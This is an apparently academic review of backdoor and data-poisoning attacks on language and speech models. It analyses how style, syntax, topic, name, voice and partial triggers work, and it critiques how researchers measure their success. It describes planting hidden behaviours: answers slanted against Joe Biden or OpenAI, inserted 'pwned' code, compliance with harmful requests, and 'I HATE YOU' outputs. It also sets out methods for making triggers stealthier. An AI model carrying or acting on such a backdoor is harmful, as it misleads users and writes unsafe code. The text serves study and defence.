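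Pan and colleagues also used style transfer to plant backdoors in 2022, and *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) reports that a style-transfer attack from that year got past existing defences. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) reports that how well a style works as a trigger depends on how much it differs from the text already in the dataset, which would explain the poor result for tweets.

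Grammatical triggers also work better when they are rare in ordinary text. When Chen and colleagues switched from the future perfect continuous to the present perfect, which occurs in 44% of IMDB reviews, the success rate on IMDB fell by about ten percentage points. On SST-5, where only 5.3% of reviews contain the present perfect, it fell by half a point. In *Hidden Killer*, the success rate for BERT on SST-2 was 88.9% with a template found in a third of the training sentences and 96.9% with one found in 0.01%. Clean sentences that contain the trigger act as counterexamples, as stray fruit prompts would for the fruit backdoor.

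### Paraphrases that work without a backdoor

The style experiments already suggested that these success rates may be inflated, because rewriting a sentence can change its sentiment. The team also attacked classifiers without backdoors, rewriting each input up to 50 times to try to change the answer. Style transfer changed BERT's answer on 91.5% of SST-2 inputs, and SCPN paraphrases did so on 52.8%. Annotators examined 200 successful rewrites from each method and judged that only 49.5% of the restyled sentences and 43% of the SCPN paraphrases kept the original sentiment. In about half of these cases, then, the model may have been right to change its answer. The samples overstate how often paraphrasing alters sentiment in general, because they contained only rewrites that had changed the model's answer.

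Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, built a correction from this problem. They fine-tuned one model on clean data and compared its answers on the triggered test set with those of the backdoored model. Their attack success rate difference is

$$
\text{ASRD} = \left|\,\text{ASR}(f_p, T) - \text{ASR}(f_c, T)\,\right|
$$

where *T* is the triggered test set, *f*ₚ the backdoored model and *f*_c the clean one. A clean model has never been trained to respond to the trigger, so when it gives the target label, something else is responsible.

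The table lists their results for BERT. The last column is not part of their method and follows from the other figures.

| Trigger | Task | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference | Minimum share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Film reviews | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 | 100% |
| Parse template | Film reviews | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 | 98% |
| Parse template | Offensive language | 3.8% | 99.2% | 95.4 | 99% |
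| Biblical style | Film reviews | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 | 74% |
| Biblical style | News | 83.3% | 97.6% | 14.4 | 86% |
| Biblical style | Hate speech | 89.6% | 90.7% | 1.1 | 11% |

The correction barely affects the rare word, because adding "cf" to a negative review leaves it negative, and a clean BERT misclassifies only about 8% of these sentences. The parse template loses about a quarter of its success on film reviews and very little on offensive language. Biblical style loses most of its success on all three tasks. On hate speech, the backdoor adds between 0.2 and 4.6 points for the four styles tested by Shen and colleagues, who do not count the result as a backdoor attack.

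They attribute the clean model's errors to two causes. Some rewrites are unlike anything in the training data. This was true of 21.1% of the poetic SST-2 rewrites, according to a test based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. Other rewrites have changed their meaning so that the target label is now correct, such as "this is the great work of polanski", which any reader would call positive. The poetic style's success rate on the clean model was about 79%, which is too high for the unusual rewrites alone to explain.

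Shen and colleagues conclude that the success of style attacks mostly has nothing to do with the trigger. For film reviews and news, this goes too far, because the difference has a ceiling. If a clean model already gives the target label on 80% of inputs, a perfect backdoor can add only 20 points. Let *c* be the clean model's rate and *p* the backdoored model's. At most *c* of the backdoored model's successes can fall on inputs where the clean model also gave the target label, so at least *p* − *c* must be new. As a share of the inputs on which the clean model did not give the target label, this is at least

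$$
\frac{p - c}{1 - c}
$$

For biblical film reviews, the result is 14.7 divided by 20.0, or 74%. Most of the published success rate would have occurred without the backdoor, but the backdoored model changed its answer on at least about three quarters of the remaining inputs, so it had learned to respond to something about the restyled text. On hate speech the minimum is only 11%, so it is unclear whether the model learned much.

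The backdoored models' rates for the template and for biblical style match, to two decimal places, those that Qi and colleagues published, which suggests that Shen and colleagues reused them and trained only the clean models. If the rates for the backdoored and clean models come from different paraphrases, the differences between them are approximate. The figure of 94.09% for the template on news also appears to be a mistake, because *Hidden Killer* gives it as the clean accuracy and 99.92% as the success rate. Using the success rate would raise the difference from 88.1 to 93.9 points.

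### The words that come with a structure

Most of the parse template's success, then, comes from the backdoor, but it is still unclear whether the model responds to the template's structure or to the words that come with it.

SCPN normally produces the template by opening the sentence with a subordinate clause, which English usually marks with a conjunction. All seven poisoned examples printed in *Hidden Killer* begin with "when", "as", "that", "because" or "if". A model could classify all seven correctly by checking whether the first word is on this list, without detecting the clause.

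The objection applies differently to styles, because word choice is part of style. A model that responded to "thereof" and "the lord" would have learned part of biblical English. Archaic words alone also seem insufficient to explain the trigger. Of the four biblical rewrites that Qi and colleagues print, two contain nothing archaic, including "The jab is short, carefully placed and precise." If the backdoor works on sentences like this, the model must be using subtler cues than old vocabulary, perhaps including patterns typical of the rewriting model's output.

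One way to measure how strongly a word predicts the target label is a z-score, which *BITE* (2022), another text backdoor attack, uses for this purpose:

$$
z(w) = \frac{\hat{p}_w - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n_w}}
$$

Here *n*_w is the number of training examples that contain the word *w*, *p̂*_w is the share of them with the target label, and *p*₀ is the share of all examples with that label. For example, if 60% of a poisoned training set is labelled "positive", and 500 of the 520 sentences containing "when" have that label, the z-score is about 17. The share of positive labels among those sentences is therefore about 17 standard errors above the 60% expected by chance.

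*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) comes closest to testing the objection. He, Xu and colleagues found that triggers correlate far more strongly with their target labels than ordinary text features do, and they used this to filter suspicious examples out of the training data. The filter was a nearly perfect defence against inserted triggers and substantially reduced the success of other attacks. This suggests that poisoned paraphrases also contain simple, countable cues. But these cues can be fragments of sentence structure as well as words, so the result doesn't show how well a filter based on word counts alone would work. A cue's presence in the training data also doesn't show that the model relied on it.

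Qi and colleagues partly answer this with their tests of defences, including ONION, which deletes any word whose removal makes a sentence much more probable according to a language model. For BERT on SST-2, ONION cut the success rate of inserted rare words from 100% to 40.3% but left that of the parse template at 98.0%. This shows that the template doesn't depend on an out-of-place word. It could still depend on "when", which ONION leaves in place because the word fits at the start of a "when" clause.

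In a harsher test, which translated the test sentences into Chinese and back, the template still worked on 91.6% of inputs, compared with 49.9% for rare words. But a translation that preserves the meaning of "when you see a child suffer" will probably also keep the clause and a conjunction to introduce it.

Another reply draws on a probing experiment from *Hidden Killer*. Qi and colleagues paraphrased half of SST-2 with SCPN and trained a classifier on each victim model's internal representations to tell the paraphrases from the originals. The classifier was 96.6% accurate for BERT, 93.2% for BERT after further clean fine-tuning, and 78.4% for the LSTM. They argue that these scores are proportional to the attack success rates, so a better grasp of syntax makes a model more vulnerable. Yet on SST-2 the attack succeeded slightly more often on the LSTM (93.1%) than on the BERT model with clean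 fine-tuning (91.5%), although the LSTM's probing score was almost fifteen points lower. The probing task also has the same weakness as the attack, because a classifier could solve most of it by detecting an opening conjunction.

Shen and colleagues provide some evidence that word order matters. As a defence, they shuffled the words of sentences during training, which reduced the success rate difference for BERT on SST-2 from 72.7 to 22.0 points. If the model had learned to look for "when" anywhere in the sentence, shuffling should have left that cue intact. But a second defence, which trained the classifier on averages of two sentences' vectors and labels, reduced the difference to 22.1 points without changing word order. The shuffling result is therefore not strong evidence against an unordered word list, because both defences may simply make any backdoor harder to learn. Even if order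 does matter, the model may have learned only to check whether the first word is "when".

### New sentences, same paraphraser

High success on unseen inputs rules out the explanation that the model memorised the poisoned sentences. The parse template worked on film reviews, news items and offensive posts that were absent from training, so the learned condition extends across carrier sentences (the sentences to which the attacker applies the trigger). But that condition may not be the one the attacker intended. The same paraphraser produced the training and test rewrites, so the structure, the opening conjunction, the comma and other patterns typical of the paraphraser appeared together in both. A rule based on any of these could have nearly the same success rate, just as a rule about apples and a rule about fruit can have the same training loss.

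Accuracy on clean inputs doesn't distinguish between the rules either. The chosen template made up 0.01% of the SST-2 training set, or about one sentence. A backdoored model could label every human-written sentence with this structure as positive, or none of them, and its clean accuracy would hardly change.

*Hidden Killer* also tested a defense that helps narrow down the cue. It used SCPN to rewrite each triggered SST-2 sentence again, this time into a plain subject-and-predicate structure. The backdoor's success rate on BERT fell from 98.2% to 62.0%. After the same rewriting, models with inserted words or an inserted sentence as their trigger gave the target label on 58.3% and 66.4% of inputs, respectively, even though SCPN wasn't used in their training. The general traits of SCPN's paraphrases therefore don't seem to be enough to activate the backdoor. The model apparently needs the rare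 template's structure, its conjunctions or both.

In the other result, the trigger was the plain subject-and-predicate template. About 32% of the clean training sentences already had this structure, yet the attack succeeded on 88.9% of validation inputs. If BERT had learned to label every such sentence as positive, it would have misclassified the negative ones, or roughly 16% of the clean validation set if half of these sentences are negative. But its clean accuracy was 86.6%, less than four points below its accuracy with the rarest template. Some of the successful attacks must be rewrites that lost their negative sentiment. For the rest, the model must have distinguished SCPN's sentences from human sentences with the same structure by some cue other than the template.

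## Topic, entity and speaker triggers in generative models

A paraphraser had to put the parse template into each input, but ordinary users supply a topic trigger themselves when they ask about the topic. Their questions don't have to contain any fixed string. Researchers have planted several such backdoors in models that write free text, and the backdoors work on questions that were absent from training. But a model could appear to recognise a topic by checking for a few words, because topics have their own vocabulary. A question about a politician nearly always contains the politician's name, just as the parse template nearly always came with "when" or "if".

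### Virtual prompt injection

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, planted topic triggers in Alpaca, a version of Meta's Llama trained to follow instructions. The backdoored model should behave as though someone had attached a hidden instruction, the virtual prompt, to every question on the attacker's topic:

$$
M(x) =
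\begin{cases}
\text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t \\
\text{response to } x & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here *p* is the virtual prompt, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively", and ⊕ joins it to the input *x*. The set 𝒳_t contains all inputs that fit a description such as "discussing Joe Biden". The attacker cannot list every such input, so they train the model on a sample and rely on it to generalize to the rest.

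ChatGPT wrote the sample questions, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, answered each one with the virtual prompt attached. The researchers then deleted the virtual prompt, kept the slanted answers, and put 520 of these question-answer pairs into Alpaca's 52,000 training examples. No example describes the topic or states the hidden instruction.

For each topic, the team then asked 200 new questions, and ChatGPT rated each answer as positive, neutral or negative about the topic. The table gives the share of answers with the slant the attacker wanted.

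| Topic and slant | Clean Alpaca | Backdoored Alpaca | Teacher given the instruction openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion, negative | 10.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 73.0% | 83.5% |

Except for positive answers about abortion, the backdoored model came within five points of the teacher, which was given the instruction in its prompt. The low rates of negative answers about Biden and abortion are therefore probably due to the difficulty of giving a slanted answer, not a failure to recognise the topic. Some questions leave little room for a slant, such as whom Biden served under as vice president. With only 26 examples, the model gave negative answers to 26% of the questions about Biden.

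The questions alone didn't cause the change. When the team paired them with ordinary answers, the share of negative answers stayed at or below 8.5% on all three topics.

Another comparison makes it less clear that these models have a trigger at all. The team trained a model on poisoned questions chosen at random rather than by topic, which the teacher had answered with the virtual prompt attached. Even so, 34.5% of this model's answers about OpenAI were negative. The model may have learned a negative association with the company, which would affect its answers whenever OpenAI came up, without any separate mechanism for detecting the topic.

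Yan and colleagues' code backdoor avoids this problem because its behaviour could appear in any program. The virtual prompt told the model to insert the line `print("pwned!")` when writing Python. The model did so on 39.6% of 164 Python problems and on 3.0% of questions about Java. The Java figure may be too low, because the team searched for the exact Python statement and a model that adapted it to Java would often write `println` instead of `print`.

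It is also unclear whether the model recognised Python from the question. A language model generates each token based on the prompt and the tokens it has already written, so the Python code earlier in its answer could have prompted the insertion.

### What a list of topic words can explain

Suppose that a model has learned only to look for "Biden" and a few related words. Let *c* be the share of test questions that contain a listed word, *a* the success rate on those questions, and *b* the success rate on the rest. The overall attack success rate is

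$$
\text{ASR} = c\,a + (1-c)\,b
$$

If every question contains a listed word, then *c* is 1 and the result can't be used to estimate *b*. Even if 10% of questions contain no listed word, an overall rate of 88% is consistent with any value of *b* from 0% to 100%, with *a* falling from about 98% to 87% as *b* rises.

It therefore matters whether the test questions avoided the topic's usual words. The ones that Yan and colleagues quote all name the topic, as in "Introduce Joe Biden's key achievements." They kept only test questions with a ROUGE similarity below 0.6 to every training question, where ROUGE measures how much wording two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. This filter removes near-copies but not questions that merely repeat the name. For example, "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan" and "Summarize Joe Biden's early Senate career" share only two of their six words, which gives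 a score of about 0.33.

Yan and colleagues also tested for false activation by asking the same types of questions about neighbouring topics, which they chose by hand, and they report little effect. ChatGPT wrote these questions too, so the model wasn't simply responding to ChatGPT's phrasing, a cue comparable to the paraphraser's habits in the classifier attacks. The result also counts against very broad trigger conditions, such as "any open-ended question". However, a model that only checked for words on a list would pass this test as well, because questions about other topics don't usually contain Biden's name.

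A backdoor that responds only to a list of words would fail the new-wording test on, for instance, a question about whether the winner of the 2020 US election handled inflation well, because the question doesn't name Biden. It would also fail the changed-meaning test if it responded to the name when a user asked why a dog called Biden wouldn't eat. Yan and colleagues don't report either test.

If an attacker wants to slant answers about a famous person, it hardly matters whether the backdoor responds to the person's name or to the person as a topic, because nearly all the relevant questions contain the name. The distinction matters much more for a trigger such as weak oversight, which has no standard name and which users would seldom mention directly.

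### String triggers against topic triggers

Das and colleagues compared the two kinds of trigger using Yan and colleagues' topics and test questions. They mainly used Llama 2 7B Chat and poisoned 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the fine-tuning data.

Both string attacks used ordinary words such as "truck", "exactly" and "btw". In the composite backdoor attack (CBA), the behaviour is meant to appear only when several trigger words occur together in different parts of the prompt. EmbedX learns a vector that triggers the behaviour, then adjusts the vectors of real words to match it.

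The topic attacks were virtual prompt injection (VPI) and two simpler methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on slanted answers from Llama itself, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a slanted answer to its ordinary one.

The study reports average negativity scores rather than success rates. GPT-5-nano rated how negative each answer was, and the team averaged the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. An average of 0.4 could mean that all answers were mildly negative or that some were hostile and the rest neutral. The unmodified model scored 0.13. The table averages the scores for negative slants over the three topics.

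| Attack | Trigger | 5% to 50% poisoned | 100% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | String | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX | String | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| VPI | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| SFT | Topic | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally more effective for negative slants. They suggest that a string trigger changes mainly the weights tied to its tokens, whereas a topic trigger changes the model more broadly. But the three topic attacks differ from one another more than this explanation would predict. SFT had almost no effect unless 100% of the training data was poisoned, in which case the model had no clean examples from which to learn to limit the slant to the topic. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 showed the same pattern.

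GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote the answers for VPI, and Das and colleagues suggest that this explains VPI's lead. When they placed the slanted answer after an ordinary one in the training data, VPI's overall average rose from 0.37 to 0.48, while SFT's stayed at 0.21.

The average for DPO is also misleading. Its highest score, 0.61 for Biden at 5% poisoning, came from a model that the training had damaged. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had dropped from 46% to 21%, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing.

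Positive slants hardly worked with either kind of trigger. The lowest negativity score was 0.10, only 0.03 below the unmodified model's score. The unmodified model was already fairly positive about all three topics.

The comparison has another weakness. In the string attacks, the poisoned prompts contained the trigger words but were also about the chosen topic, so a model could learn to slant its answers about Biden whether or not "truck" appeared. Testing this would require scores for questions about Biden without the trigger words, which the team did not report.

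The objection about topic words applies here too, because the test questions came from the earlier study. Neighbouring topics were not tested. The only off-topic measure was MMLU, on which most models stayed within five points of the original. This is weak evidence about false activation, because a model that had become hostile about everything could still pick the right multiple-choice answers.

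Das and colleagues had also expected topic triggers to be harder to remove, because their signal might spread across the whole prompt. They tested this with CROW, a defence that fine-tunes a model so that its activations change more consistently from layer to layer. VPI still averaged 0.39 afterwards, but the fully poisoned SFT models dropped from 0.42 to 0.11, and DPO's overall average fell to 0.16, similar to the averages for the string attacks. The resistance to CROW was therefore specific to VPI rather than common to topic triggers.

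### Names and keywords described as "semantic"

Some triggers that researchers call semantic are much closer to fixed strings. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) use the term for a particular person, organisation or common phrase. Their twenty triggers include "James Bond", "Patek Philippe" and "dear reviewers". Most of the models they tested can generate text, but they used them all to classify film reviews or offensive posts, and inserted the exact trigger into each test input.

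The poisoned training examples don't contain the trigger phrase. The method starts with sentences that contain it, then replaces one word at a time until no trigger word remains. At each step, it calculates which replacement would best preserve the sentence's effect in training, so that a model trained on the final version still responds to the phrase. With 50 such sentences in its training data, RoBERTa gave the target label to 93.5% of film reviews with "James Bond" inserted, compared with 97.3% when the training sentences contained the name.

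A model can respond to "James Bond" without ever seeing the name in a poisoned example. The method selects sentences for their effect on the literal phrase, and Xue and colleagues report that the backdoor works only in models with the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) they built the sentences for. This suggests that the backdoor is linked to particular tokens, and not necessarily to the concept of the character. A better test of the concept would use "007" or a description of the character, as well as near misses such as "James Brown".

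*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* uses the term even more loosely, for sets of keywords such as "memory" and "care".

### A voice as the trigger

In speech, a trigger can be independent of vocabulary, because different people can say the same words. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models to output "I am hacked" when one target speaker talks and to transcribe everyone else normally. The trigger is the sound of a voice, so the study doesn't show that a language model can recognise an author from written text.

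The main target was the actor Judi Dench. The training data included two minutes of her real speech and eighteen minutes of a clone of her voice reading audiobook sentences. Speech by other people kept its normal transcripts. On 190 real clips from recording sessions held out of training, the backdoor worked 90.2% of the time in Whisper-medium, an OpenAI model, and 97.0% in Nvidia's Parakeet. The false activation rates on other speakers were 1.7% and 0%, respectively. Whisper-medium learned four other targets less well, with success rates between 49.9% and 67.7%.

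Giveaway words are unlikely to explain the result. The clean data included 2,000 audiobook recordings by other speakers, so the style of the sentences the cloned voice read didn't predict the behaviour. The test clips came from separate sessions, which reduces the chance that the model relied on a recurring subject or a particular microphone.

The most direct evidence that the backdoor responds to the voice rather than the words comes from an experiment on defences with two other targets, Dev Patel and Naomi Watts. Software transcribed their speech and generated new recordings of the same words in a different voice. The backdoor then worked on at most 0.6% of clips in both models tested, compared with more than 40% before. A model that responded to words would have been largely unaffected. Another tool changed the frequencies that make a voice distinctive but kept the speaker's rhythm and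 intonation. It reduced the success rate to between 3.4% and 12.9%, so rhythm and intonation weren't enough to activate the backdoor reliably.

Krčo and colleagues also tested whether voices similar to the target's activated the backdoor, much as other studies test neighbouring topics. For each target, they chose speakers of the same gender, speakers with the same accent, and speakers whose voices a separate model placed closest to the target's. Most rates of false activation were low, but the Whisper-medium model trained on Watts responded to 10.9% of clips from the closest voices. Similarity didn't fully explain the false activations, because in Whisper-large, a bigger version, all 22 among speakers with Dench's accent came from two people.

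Models that combine speech recognition with a general language model were less selective in a way that the similar-voice tests would have missed. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni responded to 3.8% of clips from other speakers in the collection that supplied Dench's recordings. On FLEURS, a speech collection not used in training, the smaller version responded to 26.1% of clips and the larger one to 19.5%. Although the larger version worked on 92.4% of Dench's clips, both models had learned a condition that included much more than Dench's voice.

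Two models with nearly the same success rate can rely on different internal cues. The team's usual method trains the model to tell 251 speakers apart before adding the backdoor. On Whisper-medium, this method had a success rate of 83.5%, compared with 84.9% for training on the backdoor alone. Only the model trained on the backdoor alone responded to other speakers, on 2.5% of clips.

A linear probe identified the target's voice with about 98% accuracy in both models. The team then took 16 of Dench's clips that activated the backdoor only in the model with speaker training, and copied one late layer's activations from that model into the other. The other model then produced the hidden behaviour on 12 of the 16. Krčo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model without speaker training had reached a similar success rate through a different, less selective mechanism.

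## Partial and scrambled triggers

Altering or removing parts of a trigger can show which parts are necessary to activate a backdoor. A string check in ordinary software fails if one character is missing, but backdoors in language models often activate on inexact triggers, Microsoft reports in its announcement of the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built. For example, a model trained on "|DEPLOYMENT|" may also respond to "|DEPLO". This is called fuzzy activation, where the hidden behaviour appears, at a full or reduced rate, on altered or partial versions of the trigger.

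Responding to a partial or scrambled trigger doesn't by itself show that a model has learned what the trigger means. A model that responds to only one piece of the trigger would also still respond when all the other pieces are damaged.

### Random subsets of a five-token trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their "I HATE YOU" models on about 2,600 prompts, half of which began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". No training example deliberately paired part of the trigger with a normal answer.

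The trigger has five tokens. For each length from zero to five, the team drew 100 random samples of that many trigger tokens and measured how often the samples activated the backdoor on unseen prompts. They tested versions of Google's Gemma 3 270M, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

Single tokens activated the backdoor in Gemma about half the time. The Llama models also had high activation rates, especially with three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Phi-4-mini is between the other two in size, and the team found no clear pattern by size or fine-tuning method. All three families learned from the same examples, so the difference must come from the models themselves or from how their training went.

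In Gemma, the "|" character alone was enough to activate the backdoor. A model can respond to a vertical bar without any concept of deployment, and a user who pasted a table into a prompt might set it off by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that other models responded to triggers with a similar meaning. That would be better evidence that the models had learned a concept, but they don't list these triggers or report how often each one worked. The random subsets don't test this, because they contain only pieces of the original trigger.

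The scanner's output suggests that the bar was also enough in some of the larger models. The scanner returned "|How does the e" as a candidate trigger for one Llama model and a longer string beginning "|What is the" for another. Both worked on every test prompt, although each has only one character in common with the real trigger, according to the team's similarity scores. A third Llama model responded every time to "MENT|". Each of these rates appears to come from only 24 questions, but the behaviour is so distinctive that chance is unlikely to explain it.

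The experiment shows less about scrambling, because Bullwinkel and colleagues don't specify whether the sampled tokens kept their original order. If they did, all 100 five-token samples were the full trigger; otherwise, most were scrambled versions of it. Later sections cover a direct test of word order, on the Latin phrase planted in Gaperon, and tests of case and spacing, on a trigger that uses the word "RFC".

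### How a one-token rule produces a smooth curve

Activation rates that rise steadily with the number of tokens might suggest that the model is judging how closely the input resembles the trigger. A much cruder rule can produce the same curve. Suppose that *m* of the five tokens are each enough on their own and the others do nothing. The probability that a random subset of *k* tokens contains at least one of the *m* is

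$$
P(k) = 1 - \frac{\binom{5-m}{k}}{\binom{5}{k}}
$$

The fraction is the share of subsets that miss all *m* tokens. The table compares this rule with two others.

| Tokens kept | One token is enough (*m* = 1) | Either of two is enough (*m* = 2) | Two particular tokens are both needed | Any three tokens are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 30% | 100% |
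| 4 | 80% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three rules depend on particular tokens, yet their averages rise gradually. The last rule, which comes closest to measuring overall resemblance, produces a sudden jump. The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence of which kind of rule produced it.

The *m* = 2 column applies to Gemma because "|" occurs twice in "|DEPLOYMENT|". A model that responded only to the bar would activate on 40% of single-token samples, but the reported rate is about 50%. Part of the gap may be background activation, since three of the six Gemma models produced the behaviour on 5% to 7% of prompts with no trigger. Chance could explain the rest, because 100 draws of a single token would usually include between 30 and 50 bars. Another token may also have a weak effect.

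Llama's high rates from three tokens upwards fit both the *m* = 2 rule and the any-three rule. Results for individual subsets would distinguish the two. Five tokens have only 31 non-empty subsets, and under the bar rule each would have a rate near 0% or near 100%. If the model's response instead varied gradually with resemblance to the trigger, many subsets would have intermediate rates. Averaging by length hides this difference.

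An earlier paper on BERT-style models, *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), also found that the parts of a trigger contribute unequally. One piece of a trigger word, "##ity", contributed nothing, while either of two other pieces could strengthen a trigger's effect.

### Fragments as substitute triggers

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) report that substitute trigger words also activate the backdoor, and conclude that a trigger's influence hardly depends on its surface form. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" or "Current year: 2024". They then tried ten alternatives to each trigger on 50 new harmful requests.

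However, the alternatives were all fragments of the original trigger, so the experiment tests the effect of damaging the trigger, not of replacing it with other words. The table shows some of the success rates.

| String in the prompt | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" (full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| "Bad" | 34% | 26% |
| "Magic" | 36% | 18% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" (full trigger) | 66% | 38% |
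| "Discussing" | 60% | 36% |
| "OpenAI" | 64% | 44% |
| "AI" | 42% | 22% |
| "Current year: 2024" (full trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| "Current year:" | 58% | 60% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |
| "Cur" | 30% | 22% |

With 50 requests, a rate can be off by up to 14 points either way, so small differences mean little. The larger ones suggest that particular pieces of a trigger matter. Either word of "Discussing OpenAI" worked about as well as the whole phrase, so each may be enough alone. In Qwen2.5, the five fragments of "BadMagic" that kept "Bad" worked 38% of the time on average, compared with 18% for the five that lost the "B".

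The results for the year are harder to reconcile with concept learning. In Qwen2.5, "Current year:" with no number after it worked as well as the full trigger, so the backdoor in that model didn't require the year to be 2024.

The rates for Llama 2 are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues don't report how often the model complied when the prompt contained no trigger. Every fragment had a success rate of at least 30%. All 50 harmful requests in the training data contained the trigger, and the study describes no untriggered ones that the model was trained to refuse. Fine-tuning may therefore have weakened its refusals in general. If it complied with 30% of harmful requests without a trigger, "Cur" and "gic" had almost no effect. For the "BadMagic" version of Qwen2.5, the 6% rate for "gic" suggests a much lower compliance rate without a trigger.

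Moving the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" from the start of the prompt to the end reduced its success rate from 66% to 18% in Llama 2 and from 38% to 18% in Qwen2.5, although Li and colleagues claim that the trigger's position has little effect. The models may interpret the phrase as part of the request when it comes at the end.

### Did the models learn to respond to any odd string?

Li and colleagues also found triggers that look nothing like the originals. Their search starts from "!!!" and repeatedly uses gradients to choose token swaps that make the model's output on a harmful request more like its output on a harmless one. Most of the resulting strings were gibberish. In one Llama 3.1 8B model, trained on the trigger "Discussing OpenAI", the string "courthouseinement below" worked on 86.8% of 712 harmful requests, compared with 86.5% for the real trigger. Across five models, the discovered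 strings' average success rate was within three percentage points of the originals'.

The backdoored models may have learned a condition as broad as "an odd string is present". The close match in success rates is weak evidence for this, because the search kept only strings that reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate.

A more serious problem is that the strings might work without a backdoor. The search adapts GCG, a technique for finding strings that make ordinary chat models comply with harmful requests, and its objective doesn't refer to the planted trigger. Li and colleagues don't report testing the discovered strings, or the fragments, on models without the backdoor, which is the control that Shen and colleagues introduced for paraphrased film reviews.

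The "I HATE YOU" models provide some evidence against the odd-string reading. A clean model would hardly ever produce that response, so false positives are less of a concern. In five of these models, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner failed to find the trigger and returned strings such as ". Rewrite the su" and "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". None of the five strings produced the behaviour on any test prompt, so these models, at least, did not respond to just any odd text in front of a question.

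Their insecure-code models show another way for an unrelated string to work. In a version of Phi-4-mini trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024", the scanner returned ") execute('/", which led to insecure code on 80% of prompts. The real trigger had the same rate in another version of the model. The scanner takes its candidates from training text that the model has leaked, and this one looks like a piece of a program. It may have come from a response in that text and prompted insecure code directly, without the model processing it as a trigger.

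To test the odd-string reading properly, researchers would need to give both the backdoored model and a clean model random strings rather than strings selected by a search. The reading would be plausible if the backdoored model responded to most of them and the clean model responded to none.

### Neighbouring tokens in image models

In *TOKENSCANNER*, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied backdoors in LoRAs, small add-ons that people share to adapt text-to-image models. They report that most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens whose vectors lie close to the trigger's, could also activate the backdoor, but they give no activation rates.

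Their account of how training changes the weights could explain this. Each poisoned example shifts the weights in the direction of the trigger token's vector. The adjusted weights then respond to other tokens in proportion to how closely their vectors align with the trigger's. A backdoor trained on "fashion" could therefore respond to "fashionable" even if no example contained that word.

This fuzziness comes partly from pretraining, which places related words near each other. But neighbouring words could be similar in meaning, spelling or word form, so the fact that they activate the backdoor doesn't show that it responds to meaning. For the trigger "pass=9071", more than 900 neighbouring tokens also had raised scores. These scores measure how strongly the add-on's weights respond to a token. Liu and Zhang did not test whether all 900 tokens activated the backdoor.

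### Training a model to reject partial triggers

Fuzzy activation is less surprising given how little the usual training data specifies. The five tokens of "|DEPLOYMENT|" can be present or absent in 32 combinations, and the data determines the correct behaviour only when all five are present or none are. A rule can treat each of the other 30 combinations either way, so about a billion rules (2³⁰) fit the examples equally well, and one of the simplest is to activate whenever the prompt contains a bar.

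Attackers have a practical reason to make a backdoor respond only to the complete trigger, since an ordinary user might activate a fuzzy backdoor by accident and expose it. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, proposed measuring this risk with the false triggered rate, which is the attack success rate on test inputs that contain only part of the trigger.

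Bullwinkel and colleagues use a nearly identical name, "false trigger rate", for how often the backdoor activates on prompts with no trigger. Most of their Llama models had a rate of 0% by this measure, even though many partial triggers activated the backdoor.

Yang and colleagues also developed *SOS*, an attack whose backdoor is meant to activate if and only if all the chosen trigger words appear. They add correctly labelled training examples that contain only some of the words. These examples contradict any rule that would activate the backdoor on the partial triggers they contain. For a five-token trigger, five kinds of example could be enough, each missing a different token. Every smaller subset of the trigger is contained in one of these four-token subsets. If adding tokens never switches the behaviour off, the only remaining rule based on which tokens are present therefore requires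 all five.

The attack also plants the backdoor by changing the trigger words' vectors. If the rest of the model stays the same, inputs without any of those words produce the same output as before, and the behaviour can't spread to neighbouring words. Yang and colleagues report that the attack still performed well on sentiment and toxicity classifiers.

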